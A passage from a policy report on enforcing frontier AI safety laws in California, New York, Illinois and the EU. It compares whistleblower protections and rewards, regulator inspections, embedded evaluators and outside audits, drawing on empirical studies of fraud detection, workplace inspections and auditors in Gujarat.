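The general law therefore works well for most employees when a developer breaks a definite promise, but less well when the framework is vague. If the developer promised only "appropriate testing", an employee outside the safety team who thinks the tests were dangerously inadequate may have no violation to report. She might still sue under the common law if the company fires her. Luskin (2025) notes in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that California courts already allow suits over firings that violate public policy.

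A covered employee can report a danger or a violation before any harm occurs. The Public Press misread the act when it reported that most safety concerns qualify for protection only after someone has been hurt. The requirement of actual harm is in the definition of a critical safety incident, which helps determine who is a covered employee. Luskin's stronger criticism is that the employee must judge whether the possible harm would reach the act's threshold for a catastrophe. Even experts disagree about such estimates. New York relies on its existing whistleblower law, which covers a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety and sets no such threshold.

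### Who uncovers corporate fraud

The best evidence on how often insiders expose misconduct comes from Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*. They started with 2,171 shareholder class actions from 1996 to 2004 and kept those against American companies with at least $750 million in assets. After dropping cases that judges had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million, they had 216 left. For each one, they searched about 800 news articles to identify who first revealed the alleged fraud.

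Dyck and colleagues found that employees uncovered the fraud in 17 percent of the cases they studied. Journalists and regulators from outside the financial markets each uncovered 13 percent, and auditors 10 percent. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator that polices such fraud, uncovered only 7 percent. Most of these other monitors had to look for fraud, while employees came across it in their work.

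The figure for employees is probably too low, because the study credits only whoever started the chain of events that exposed the fraud. It does not count Sherron Watkins, the Enron whistleblower, because *The Wall Street Journal*'s Texas edition had already raised the alarm. If an employee secretly tipped off a reporter, the reporter gets the credit. Frontier developers also face fewer outside monitors than the companies in the study did, so detection would depend more on their staff. But the sample contains only frauds that came to light, and most frauds probably never do.

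Of the employees who exposed fraud and gave their names, 82 percent said that as a result they were fired, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 introduced protection against such retaliation, but Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that this changed how often employees exposed fraud. They had only about two years of data after the act, so they could have missed a small or slow effect. Still, the result is discouraging for SB 53, which also offers employees protection but no reward.

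Employees seem more likely to expose fraud when they can earn money by doing so. In healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills and an insider who exposes fraud can often claim a share of what the government recovers, employees uncovered 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in all other industries. Healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, but the gap remained after several of these differences were controlled for.

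### Rewards for information

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in a case if the penalties and other sums ordered exceed $1 million. It awarded more than $60 million to 48 people in fiscal 2025, which ended that September, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* notes that this was down from $255 million the year before and $600 million in 2023. The totals vary a lot because a few cases lead to very large awards, such as one for $279 million in 2023. In fiscal 2026, the SEC had awarded more than $88 million to 25 people by August, Whistleblower Network News reports.

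Some employees of frontier developers could already qualify. A company that lies to investors about its safety tests may be committing securities fraud, whether or not its shares trade on an exchange. The SEC is a federal authority, so SB 53 would protect a covered employee who reported the violation to it. But the SEC would have to show that the lie mattered to investors, and a lie about a test that protects only people with no stake in the company might not.

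California could instead pay for tips that lead to penalties under SB 53, but the cap of $1 million per violation would keep the rewards small. At the SEC's rates, the engineer would receive between $200,000 and $600,000 if the company paid the likely maximum of $2 million for the skipped test and the false report. If the court counted only one violation, she would get nothing, because the SEC pays rewards only when penalties exceed $1 million.

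The engineer might have much more to lose. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to Sayidali and colleagues. If the engineer had the same amount at stake and a three in five chance that her tip would lead to the maximum penalty, a 30 percent reward would be worth $360,000 to her on average. If she cared only about money, she would stay silent if she saw more than an 18 percent chance of losing her equity. If the penalty were $205 million, the amount needed to deter the early release when violators pay one time in five, her reward would be between $20.5 million and $61.5 million.

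Rewards could attract more tips than a small office can read. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, and roughly 12,000 of them came from two people. California would probably get far fewer, because only a few thousand people have inside knowledge of frontier models, but each tip might need an expert to assess it. Dyck and colleagues concluded in a 2007 draft of their study that rewards for exposing fraud against the government had increased detection without producing more frivolous suits.

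An employee might also let a breach grow to get a larger reward, or help commit it and then collect. The SEC deals with this by paying less to people who delay or take part. In fiscal 2025, it cut eight awards for delay and four for involvement. It can also pay more to people who first reported through their company's internal channels. A developer might respond to rewards by telling fewer employees about test results, which is harder to prevent and would leave fewer people able to notice a mistake.

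### Suits on the government's behalf

The federal False Claims Act goes further and lets a private person sue, on the government's behalf, a company that has cheated it. In this kind of suit, called *qui tam*, the whistleblower files the complaint in secret and gives her evidence to the Justice Department, which investigates and decides whether to take over the case. If it declines, she can usually continue alone. A company that loses owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim, and the whistleblower keeps between 15 and 30 percent of the recovery. In the study by Dyck and colleagues, which included only large companies, successful *qui tam* whistleblowers collected an average of $46.7 million.

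A false safety certification could lead to such a suit if the government was a customer. The Defense Department announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. If a contract required a developer to follow its framework, billing the government while hiding a skipped test might be a false claim. Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the engineer would have to show that the test was material to the government's decision to pay. Her case would be weak if officials had learned of the skipped test and kept paying.

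The law has already worked this way for cybersecurity. Brian Markus, a former cybersecurity manager at the rocket maker Aerojet Rocketdyne, sued in 2015, alleging that the company had misrepresented its compliance with the security rules in its federal contracts. The Justice Department declined to take over the case, but Markus continued it, and the company settled in 2022 for $9 million without admitting liability. He received $2.61 million. The case shows that an insider can challenge a company's account of its own compliance without the government leading the case, though this one took almost seven years.

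If the developer had deceived only private customers and the public, the False Claims Act would not apply. California could add a *qui tam* clause to SB 53 so that the engineer could seek the penalty herself if the Attorney General declined to. Since 2004, the state's Private Attorneys General Act has similarly let workers sue their employers for penalties owed to the state under labor law.

Allowing *qui tam* suits would partly remedy the problem of an Attorney General who ignores good evidence. But with penalties this small, few lawyers would take a case that needed expensive experts. The developer would also object that private lawyers should not handle evidence about weapons tests or the security of model weights. *Qui tam* suits are secret at first, but that only postpones the problem.

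Private suits under the False Claims Act also face a constitutional objection. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled that these suits are unconstitutional because the people who bring them exercise federal power without a proper appointment. The ruling went to appeal, and other courts had long upheld such suits. The objection would not apply to a California law because the appointment rules cover only federal officers.

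### Proposed protections

California's AB 1 would strengthen whistleblower protections, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, but the office does not explain how in its summary. Two other changes could extend protection indirectly. The bill would treat more kinds of events as critical safety incidents, so more employees might count as responsible for managing the risk of one. It would also lower the computing threshold to 10^25 operations, according to Mowshowitz, which could extend protection to staff at more companies. In January 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers. The legislature has not yet voted on the bill.

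US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Sayidali and colleagues explain that it would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" threat to the public or national security, even if the danger breaks no law and is far from catastrophic. It would also stop companies from forcing retaliation disputes into private arbitration, a practice that Luskin notes SB 53 permits.

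Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill in June 2026, and that version covers contractors, according to Sayidali and colleagues. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower protections. None of the three had become law by late August. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

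## Inspection by regulators

An engineer who knows that a developer skipped a test may not report it because of the risk to her career. A public agency that inspects the developer does not have to rely on her report. Its examiners read records, question staff and check systems, usually on a schedule, as inspectors already do at banks and nuclear plants.

An attorney general can also demand documents without evidence of a violation. But an office with only a few lawyers to cover every business in the state will mostly use that power after something has gone wrong, whereas examiners also make routine visits. The US Constitution allows routine inspections within limits. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. They can get one without evidence against the business by showing that they chose it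 under a neutral plan.

Routine inspections raise the chance that a violator pays a fine. Suppose examiners checked the records of every release and caught four out of five skipped tests. If the state still won a penalty in three out of five of those cases, the chance of paying would rise from the 20 percent assumed earlier to 48 percent. The fine needed to cancel the example developer's $41 million gain would fall from $205 million to about $85 million, which is still more than 40 times the likely maximum under SB 53.

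An examination can also end in an order instead of a judgment. If an examiner discovers before launch that a test is missing and can make the developer run it, the developer loses the ten days it hoped to gain by skipping it, and no court has to calculate a fine. This requires an examiner who is present before the release and an agency with the power to give orders. SB 53 provides for neither, so the Attorney General's office, which White reports is monitoring compliance with the act, has to do so from outside the companies.

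### The new office in New York

The RAISE Act creates an office within New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises about 3,000 banks, insurers and other financial companies. Large frontier developers will pay for the office. Under the text passed by the New York State Senate, DFS divides all direct and indirect costs of administering the act among them. If the office had 40 staff who cost $250,000 each, and five developers split the $10 million equally, each would owe $2 million, which the example developer would earn in 35 minutes.

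The office can require developers to submit their disclosure statements, incident reports and summaries of internal-use assessments. Each developer must also name a contact person to receive the office's questions, but the act does not explicitly require answers. Its reporting provisions also do not let the office collect test logs, question engineers under oath or run a model itself.

A large frontier developer must have a current disclosure statement on file to develop or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement contains only basic company details, so the requirement does not screen out reckless developers as a license might.

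The office could expand its role by writing rules. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, contrasts this broad authority with California, where the agency in charge has no such power. The act, as quoted in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, allows "additional reporting or publication requirements to facilitate safety and transparency", including information after an incident. A rule requiring developers to submit the records behind each transparency report would probably be allowed under that wording.

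A rule that let officials enter a developer's offices or test its models would be much harder to defend. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down smoking restrictions that health officials had adopted after the legislature failed to pass its own. The court held that the officials had made policy reserved for the legislature. A developer would cite that case and add that legislators had just rewritten the RAISE Act to match a California law with no inspections.

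### The department's record with cybersecurity certificates

DFS already runs a system in which companies certify their own compliance and examiners check it. Its cybersecurity rule, 23 NYCRR 500, took effect in March 2017 and covers companies that hold a DFS license. They must assess their risks, protect customers' data, use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and report serious breaches within 72 hours. Every year they certify that they complied during the previous year.

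DFS tightened its certification requirements in 2023. The company's highest-ranking executive and its head of information security must now both sign the certificate, and the company must keep the supporting records for five years. A company that fell short can instead file an acknowledgment listing the requirements it missed and when it will meet them. Executives who discover a problem in March can therefore disclose it in April rather than sign a false certificate.

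The department has penalized companies of very different sizes:

- **Residential Mortgage Services** paid $1.5 million in March 2021. During a routine examination, DFS found a 2019 breach that the lender had never reported. An intruder had got into the email account of an employee who handled borrowers' personal data, and the company had not investigated whose data was exposed.
- **National Securities Corporation**, a brokerage, paid $3 million in April 2021. It had suffered four breaches and failed to report two of them. It had also certified that it complied in 2019 although it had not fully introduced multi-factor authentication.
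- **Robinhood Crypto**, a cryptocurrency trading company, paid $30 million in August 2022 after an examination and an investigation. DFS found that its certificates were improper because its cybersecurity and its checks on suspicious transactions were both inadequate. It also had to hire an outside consultant to review its repairs.

Robinhood's penalty equaled about six days of its parent company's 2021 revenue, and part of it was for weak controls on money laundering. The other two penalties are close to the caps in the frontier AI laws. DFS can also suspend or revoke a license, which gives it more leverage than the penalties alone, but frontier developers have no such license. Carnival, a cruise company that also sold insurance, paid $5 million in 2022 and gave up its New York insurance licenses.

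These cases are good evidence that examiners can find a breach that a company has not disclosed, and that a regulator can treat a false certificate as a violation, but they are weaker evidence of how often that happens. Many of the penalized companies had already been hacked, which gave DFS a reason to look closely at what they had certified. Nobody knows how many false certificates came from companies that were not hacked. Similarly, a developer that skips a biological-weapons test will usually not have an incident that gives a regulator reason to check its certification.

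The cybersecurity rule is also easier to check than a frontier AI framework. DFS wrote the rule's requirements, so an examiner can check whether multi-factor authentication is switched on, whereas a framework contains whatever the developer chose to promise. Under the rule, a material failure to comply for any 24-hour period is enough to count as a violation. The RAISE Act's penalty clause has no equivalent provision for counting violations.

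### The EU AI Office

The European Commission supervises general-purpose AI models through its AI Office. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a provider to hand over documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It has to state the purpose of the request and set a deadline.

If the documents are not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself after consulting a board of member state representatives. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through an application programming interface (API), which software uses to send requests to the model, or through other technical means, including source code. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, even if it does not suspect the provider of breaking a rule. A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt such an evaluation by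 sending a formal alert.

A regulator could run the model to find out whether it helps with biological weapons, but would need records and witnesses to establish whether the developer skipped its own test before release. The powers to obtain documents and access the model would also be of limited use for a model that a company uses only internally in California, because the duties generally begin when a provider puts a model on the EU market.

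The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, though many worked on promoting AI or on other parts of the act. That year it also advertised about €9 million of contracts for outside technical help with safety. Developers that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also promised to send the office a safety report on each of their most powerful models.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties for only four months, too short a time to judge whether its powers change what developers do. Its experience with online platforms suggests that formal cases will be slow. It opened an investigation of the social network X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, €120 million, two years later. A frontier developer may replace its leading model several times during a case of that length.

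### Evaluators inside the company

California's AB 1 would place evaluators inside large frontier developers. The state would assign them, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, whereas developers usually choose and pay their own outside auditors. The bill would also require a risk assessment before a developer uses a frontier model internally, so the evaluators could observe developers during the months before release when the public gets no information under SB 53.

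Independent oversight had support before the bill appeared. Governor Newsom issued an order on it on September 18 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight*, 2026). He also asked a group of experts whether the state should require embedded evaluators and set standards for an adequate audit (Johnson, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026). More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter that month in favor of standards for independent evaluators. Mowshowitz writes that AB 1 and its companion SB 27 carry out the recommendations of a recent report from Newsom's administration and sometimes go further.

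In the earlier example, an embedded evaluator could notice without a tip that a promised ten-day test was missing from the launch schedule, and could raise the problem while there was still time to run the test. The state might not be able to stop the launch, however, because a missing test might not justify one of AB 1's emergency orders if nothing had yet gone wrong.

An evaluator also sees little that the developer's own monitoring misses. An evaluator in OpenAI's offices might have been as unaware of the attack on Hugging Face as the company says it was. But one with access to OpenAI's records could have asked why the tests continued after the irregular behavior in May.

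The three designs would give public officials very different views of a developer.

| | New York's office | EU AI Office | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Filings listed in the act, plus any that the office adds by rule | Documents and information it needs to assess compliance | Evaluators observe from inside |
| Access to models | None provided in the reporting rules | Through an API or other means, including source code | Continuing access for evaluators |
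| Orders | Can add filing duties by rule | Can request safeguards, restriction or recall | Emergency orders from the Office of Emergency Services |
| Staffing | New office paid for by developers | More than 125 staff in 2025, plus outside experts | Evaluators assigned by the state |
| Powers begin | January 2027 | August 2026 | Not yet law |

### Whether inspections change behavior

The effect of inspections is hard to measure because inspectors tend to go where something has just gone wrong. A factory that has had an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next, whether or not anyone inspects it. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson avoided this problem in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012). California's workplace safety agency had randomly chosen some businesses in dangerous industries for inspection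 between 1996 and 2006. The researchers compared 409 of them with 409 similar businesses that had been eligible but not chosen.

Injury rates fell by 9.4 percent at the inspected businesses compared with the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. The benefit lasted for several years. Levine and colleagues found no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales or the businesses' chances of survival. This is strong evidence that an inspection can make an ordinary company safer without driving it out of business.

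Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues found much less benefit in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018). They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat on an experiment with 960 industrial plants. The regulator roughly doubled the number of inspections at a randomly chosen half of them, and scheduled the extra visits without regard to how dirty it thought a plant was. Those plants complied only slightly more often than the rest.

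The regulator usually concentrated its inspections on the plants it expected to be dirtiest. Those might receive ten a year, while half of all plants received less than one. The extra visits, assigned at random, produced more warnings but found few of the extreme polluters for whom the regulator reserved its costly penalties. Duflo and colleagues estimated that a targeted inspection cut pollution three times as much as a random one. They also found that the regulator had poor information about which plants were dirtiest, so better monitoring would have reduced pollution further.

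The two results are compatible. California's agency drew its random sample from industries it already knew were dangerous, and many safety improvements are cheap once someone has pointed out the hazard. In Gujarat, cleaner operation cost plants money, and a plant that refused to spend it was unlikely to face a large penalty if an inspector found a moderate violation. A frontier AI developer is more like the Gujarat plants when a safeguard would cost it ten days of sales and the fine is small, and more like the California workplaces when a team has forgotten a step.

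### Choosing what to inspect

A regulator that oversees only a handful of frontier developers can visit all of them every year, unlike one that oversees thousands of factories and has to choose which to visit. The choice between random and targeted inspection therefore matters mainly inside each company, where examiners cannot read every log and message and have to decide which models, tests and promises to check.

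Suppose a developer's framework and reports contain 200 promises that an examiner could check, but she has time for only 20. If the company has broken ten of them, a random sample has about a 66 percent chance of including at least one broken promise. If it has broken only one, the chance is 10 percent. Random checks are therefore more likely to expose a careless company than to find a single hidden breach, even though that breach may be the one that matters most.

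The Gujarat result suggests checking promises about the most serious risks, such as biological weapons and loss of control, at every release, and checking a random sample of the rest. Without some random checks, a developer would soon learn which promises nobody looks at. Examiners also need information to target their checks, which could come from incident reports, employee tips and outside researchers' results. This makes SB 53's narrow definition of a reportable incident a bigger drawback, because it limits what developers must report.

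The effect of inspections is harder to measure when there are few companies. Levine and colleagues had 818 businesses to study and a common kind of harm to count. With five developers and no catastrophes, researchers would learn almost nothing about whether inspections prevent catastrophes. A regulator could still vary its checks at random among releases and count broken promises, which are more frequent than catastrophes. However, a fall in broken promises might also mean that developers had made vaguer promises.

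### Examiners who side with the company

Regulators who spend years with the same few companies may come to share their point of view, a problem known as capture. Evaluators who work in a developer's offices every day are particularly at risk. In 2012 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York fired Carmen Segarra, one of its examiners at Goldman Sachs. She said that her managers had pressed her to soften a finding that the bank lacked a proper policy on conflicts of interest, and her secret recordings showed how cautious they were toward the bank. The New York Fed denied that it had fired her for her findings, and a court dismissed her lawsuit without deciding whether she was right about the bank.

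The usual remedies are to rotate examiners and restrict the jobs they can take afterward. Resident inspectors at American nuclear plants normally stay at one site for no more than seven years. Federal law makes senior bank examiners wait a year after leaving the government before working for a bank they recently examined. In AI, much of what an evaluator knows can become outdated within a year.

Rotation would not remove a state's interest in protecting a large local industry. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and colleagues studied American banks that federal and state supervisors take turns examining. Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did for the same bank. The researchers linked the difference to state supervisors' concern for the local economy and, in part, to their smaller resources. They found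 no evidence that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs in the industry.

That result is a warning for California, where most of the leading American developers have their headquarters. It also suggests having examiners from New York or Illinois take part in inspections or review the findings, a remedy that California's legislators could not easily weaken. New York's law already lets its office share reports with other government bodies, but it is unclear whether the office has the powers needed for joint inspections.

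### Finding people who can do the work

An examiner who is not an expert can check that a developer ran a test. To judge whether the test was any good, she would need to know how to get the best performance out of a model, how much help a human tester had and what the model might be concealing. Johnson notes that auditing is especially difficult for a general-purpose technology, which has no single intended use to test against. The state would again have to compete with developers' salaries to hire people with these skills.

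The pool of experts is so small that the same people move between research, AI developers and government. Some contributors to the Carnegie study of SB 53 (Ziosi et al.) have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services. Such moves bring expertise into government, but they make it harder to find an evaluator who has never worked for a developer and does not hope to.

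Fees from developers, as in New York, could pay for higher salaries if civil-service rules allow them. The EU's approach of appointing outside experts for a particular evaluation avoids employing them permanently, though the same experts may also advise developers. According to Mowshowitz, AB 1 includes a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center, which could give the state a permanent group of specialists. States could also divide the work, so that three of them don't hire separate teams to check the same biological-weapons test.

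### Keeping developers' secrets

Inspectors would see material that rival companies and foreign governments want, such as security plans, unreleased models and ways around a model's safeguards. New York's office must limit access to internal-use reports to authorized staff, and its public reports cannot include information that would compromise trade secrets or security. Such rules help prevent careless disclosure but cannot prevent theft.

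Theft of information from a regulator can do serious harm. In 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, disclosed that hackers had been reading its staff's emails for more than a year. Some of the emails contained sensitive information about banks' finances. JPMorgan Chase and BNY reportedly sent the agency less information electronically afterward, so the breach also made supervision harder.

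The safest way to protect the material from theft is to leave it on the developer's computers. Examiners can read logs there and take away only their conclusions, and evaluators can test a model without receiving its weights. Embedded evaluators are well placed to work this way. But the developer could then control what they see, or alter a record after they have read it. An agency could reduce the risk of alteration by keeping a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code computed from the file's contents. Editing the file changes the code, so an investigator with a subpoena could later check that the developer had handed over the same log. A thief would learn almost nothing from the fingerprint.

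## Audits by outside firms

Illinois's SB 315 makes each large frontier developer hire an outside firm to audit it every year, starting in 2028, but the state gives no agency the power to inspect a frontier developer. Neither California nor New York requires such audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement before the bill passed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this change first among those that narrowed the bill. SB 53 still requires developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, but a developer could truthfully answer that it uses none.

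### How the Illinois audit works

The developer chooses the auditor, and no official has to approve the choice. Under the text passed by the Illinois General Assembly, the auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that had hired two such experts for an earlier project might qualify. The audit requirement begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first counts as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The duty to have a framework also begins on January 1, 2028, so an auditor who started work that month would have almost no record of compliance to examine. The act sets no deadline for completing the audit.

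Two rules protect the auditor's independence. The developer cannot hire a firm if either has a financial interest in the other, and it cannot make any payment depend on the audit's results. The act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm that earns far more from consulting for the developer than from auditing it would be disqualified. An auditor can still take a job with the developer afterward, and the developer can replace an auditor whose report it disliked.

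The developer must give the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including the full text of anything it has published with redactions. The act does not expressly mention interviews with staff or access to the models. The developer may impose security rules, such as making auditors read documents on its premises, restricting their notes and forbidding them to keep copies. These precautions are sensible for plans that protect model weights, but they can leave an auditor with little evidence to support the findings if someone later questions them.

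The report must include:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10 of the act, which covers the framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and truthful statements;
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given the senior staff in charge enough authority;
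- the people who worked on the audit, and any conflicts of interest they have;
- the auditor's methods and the kind of information it reviewed.

The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results. The auditor does not have to check whether the developer reported every critical safety incident, because incident reports come under section 15 of the act. Yet the act sets a stricter condition for federal substitutes. A developer can comply by following an equivalent federal standard only if it requires audits of both risk assessments and incident reporting.

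Only the developer is sure to have the full report, which it must keep for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus five years. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. It also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. They can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact what it shows them. The act exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public records requests, so legislators evidently thought the state might obtain one, perhaps through a subpoena.

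Suppose an auditor asks the developer in the earlier example for the logs of its biological-weapons test and learns that there are none. The auditor would report this as a material deviation. The developer could black out the details, citing public safety, so readers might learn only that the company had departed from its framework in one respect.

A bad finding carries no penalty of its own. The Attorney General would still have to sue over the skipped test and prove that the developer skipped it, although a signed report from the developer's own auditor would be strong evidence. The report could also help California's Attorney General, since a developer will probably use the same framework in every state. That help may be the audit's most valuable effect, because SB 53 gives California no comparable source of information.

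Skipping an audit is itself a violation, with the usual maximum penalty of $1 million the first time and $3 million each time after that. If a thorough audit costs $5 million a year, a developer that skipped three would save $15 million and owe at most $7 million. But everyone would notice the missing reports, so a company that wants to avoid scrutiny would do better to hire a cheap and undemanding auditor. The act does little to prevent that. Its penalties apply only to developers, so an auditor who signs a false report would have to be pursued under some other law.

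### Checking compliance and judging adequacy

SB 315's auditor checks whether the developer did what it promised, not whether the promises were good enough. If a framework requires a ten-day test for biological weapons, the auditor can look for the test logs but does not have to say whether ten days is enough or whether the company set its danger threshold too high. If the framework promises only "appropriate testing", almost any test will pass, so compliance audits add to the incentive to write vague frameworks. The required assessment of internal controls goes a little further, but it concerns how the company is run rather than how dangerous its models are.

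In June 2026 Anthropic proposed an audit of adequacy, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes in *SB 813* (2026). An independent evaluator would receive the developer's unredacted risk report and access to its most capable models, and could question the company. The evaluator would then publish a review of how rigorous the developer's analysis was and whether its redactions were appropriate. It would also have to state any disagreement with the developer's main claims, especially its estimate of the overall risk. The evaluator would have to keep confidential information secret, but would otherwise generally be free to publish its concerns, including any about the developer's conduct during the review.

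A review of whether a developer's tests are adequate would be more useful to the public than a finding of substantial compliance, but harder to enforce. Two competent evaluators can disagree about whether a model is dangerous, and a court would hesitate to fine a company just because one evaluator thought its tests were too weak. A state could require both compliance audits, which are better suited to penalties, and adequacy reviews, which are better suited to informing customers, legislators and the developer's own board.

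### California's laws on auditors

On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws that prepare for audits without requiring any.

Under AB 1405, anyone who wants to offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from January 1, 2029 must first register with the state's Government Operations Agency, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Such an audit examines internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. A voluntary audit of whether a developer followed its SB 53 framework would probably count. To register, auditors describe their services, credentials and procedures, but the agency does not test their competence. It publishes what they submit along with a statement that it does not endorse them.

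AB 1405's independence rules are stricter than those in Illinois. An auditor cannot evaluate systems it helped design or operate, and cannot assign anyone to an audit who worked on its subject for the developer in the previous 12 months. Individual auditors cannot negotiate for a job with the developer during the audit, but they can accept one as soon as it ends. A 2025 version of the bill would have made them wait a year. Auditors must also keep their supporting documents for ten years and list any material gaps in the evidence or access they had. That list would show readers of the report if a developer had denied its auditors access to something important, but the report goes to the developer, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it.

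Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, which can remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards are exempt from AB 1405's independence rules, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

SB 813 creates a category of designated auditors called independent verification organizations. By January 2028 the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for choosing them, covering their expertise in assessing AI risks, their methods and their independence. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), they may charge market rates to the companies they assess, but not on terms that depend on the result, and no developer has to hire one. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes the bill as a "voluntary flexible framework".

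The 2025 version of SB 813 would have given developers certified by a private body a presumption against liability for harm. By July 2026 the bill proposed a state commission that would write two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and a stricter one for safety beyond it. The final version includes neither the commission nor the two sets of standards. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the identified standards is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Developers therefore have a modest reason to hire a verification organization, since a jury may regard a good assessment as evidence of care.

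### The White House accord

Six companies have promised President Trump that they will hire auditors. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company, which the White House lists as SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, it calls for four layers of control:

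1. controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use;
2. an internal team that checks those controls;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies agreed with the administration's AI task force to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor" by December 31, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They have until January 31, 2027 to set minimum internal standards, so some auditors may start work before there are any standards to check. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline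 for finishing.

A company that misses the deadline and admits it faces no legal penalty, only bad publicity and the administration's displeasure. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, Mascellino reports. The accord names no auditors, as Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) notes, so a company can meet the deadline by hiring whomever it likes. The law would matter mainly if a company lied. A developer that falsely announced an outside audit of its catastrophic-risk controls might violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements and consumer-protection law.

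| | SB 315 (Illinois) | AB 1405 and SB 813 (California) | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers have an audit? | Yes, yearly from 2028 | No | They have promised to, but no law requires it |
| Who chooses the auditor? | Developer | Developer, but only registered auditors from 2029 for covered audits | Developer |
| Who receives the report? | Developer in full; state and public with redactions | Developer | Committee of the developer's board |
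| Penalty for having no audit | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | None | None |

### When the audited company chooses and pays

In every column of the table, the developer chooses the auditor and may also pay it. This means an auditor can lose money by being honest. Suppose an audit firm makes $1 million a year in profit from a developer and expects to keep the contract for ten years. If a damaging report would give it a 50 percent chance of losing the contract, its expected loss from reporting honestly is $5 million. If a false clean report had a 10 percent chance of being exposed, a firm that considered only money would report honestly only if exposure would cost it more than $50 million.

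SB 315's ban on payment by results does not remove this problem, because the developer can pay the agreed fee in full and hire a different auditor the next year. An auditor that specializes in frontier AI may also have only five possible customers, so losing one would hurt it more than it would hurt an accounting firm with thousands of clients.

People who sell audits have raised the problem themselves. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. An auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that the White House accord needs rules for the profession, partly to stop firms that don't do the work properly from undercutting those that do. Both have a commercial interest, since strict rules would favor established firms like theirs. But the worry about undercutting is sound, because a customer who wants only a signature will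 buy the cheapest one.

### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) tested a remedy for this conflict in Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and Pande, whose study of pollution inspections there appears in the previous section, wrote it with Nicholas Ryan.

Gujarat already required many of its most polluting factories to have an outside audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who measured the factory's air and water pollution and sent the readings to the state regulator. The researchers took 473 factories subject to this rule and randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system for two years. The other 240 continued as before.

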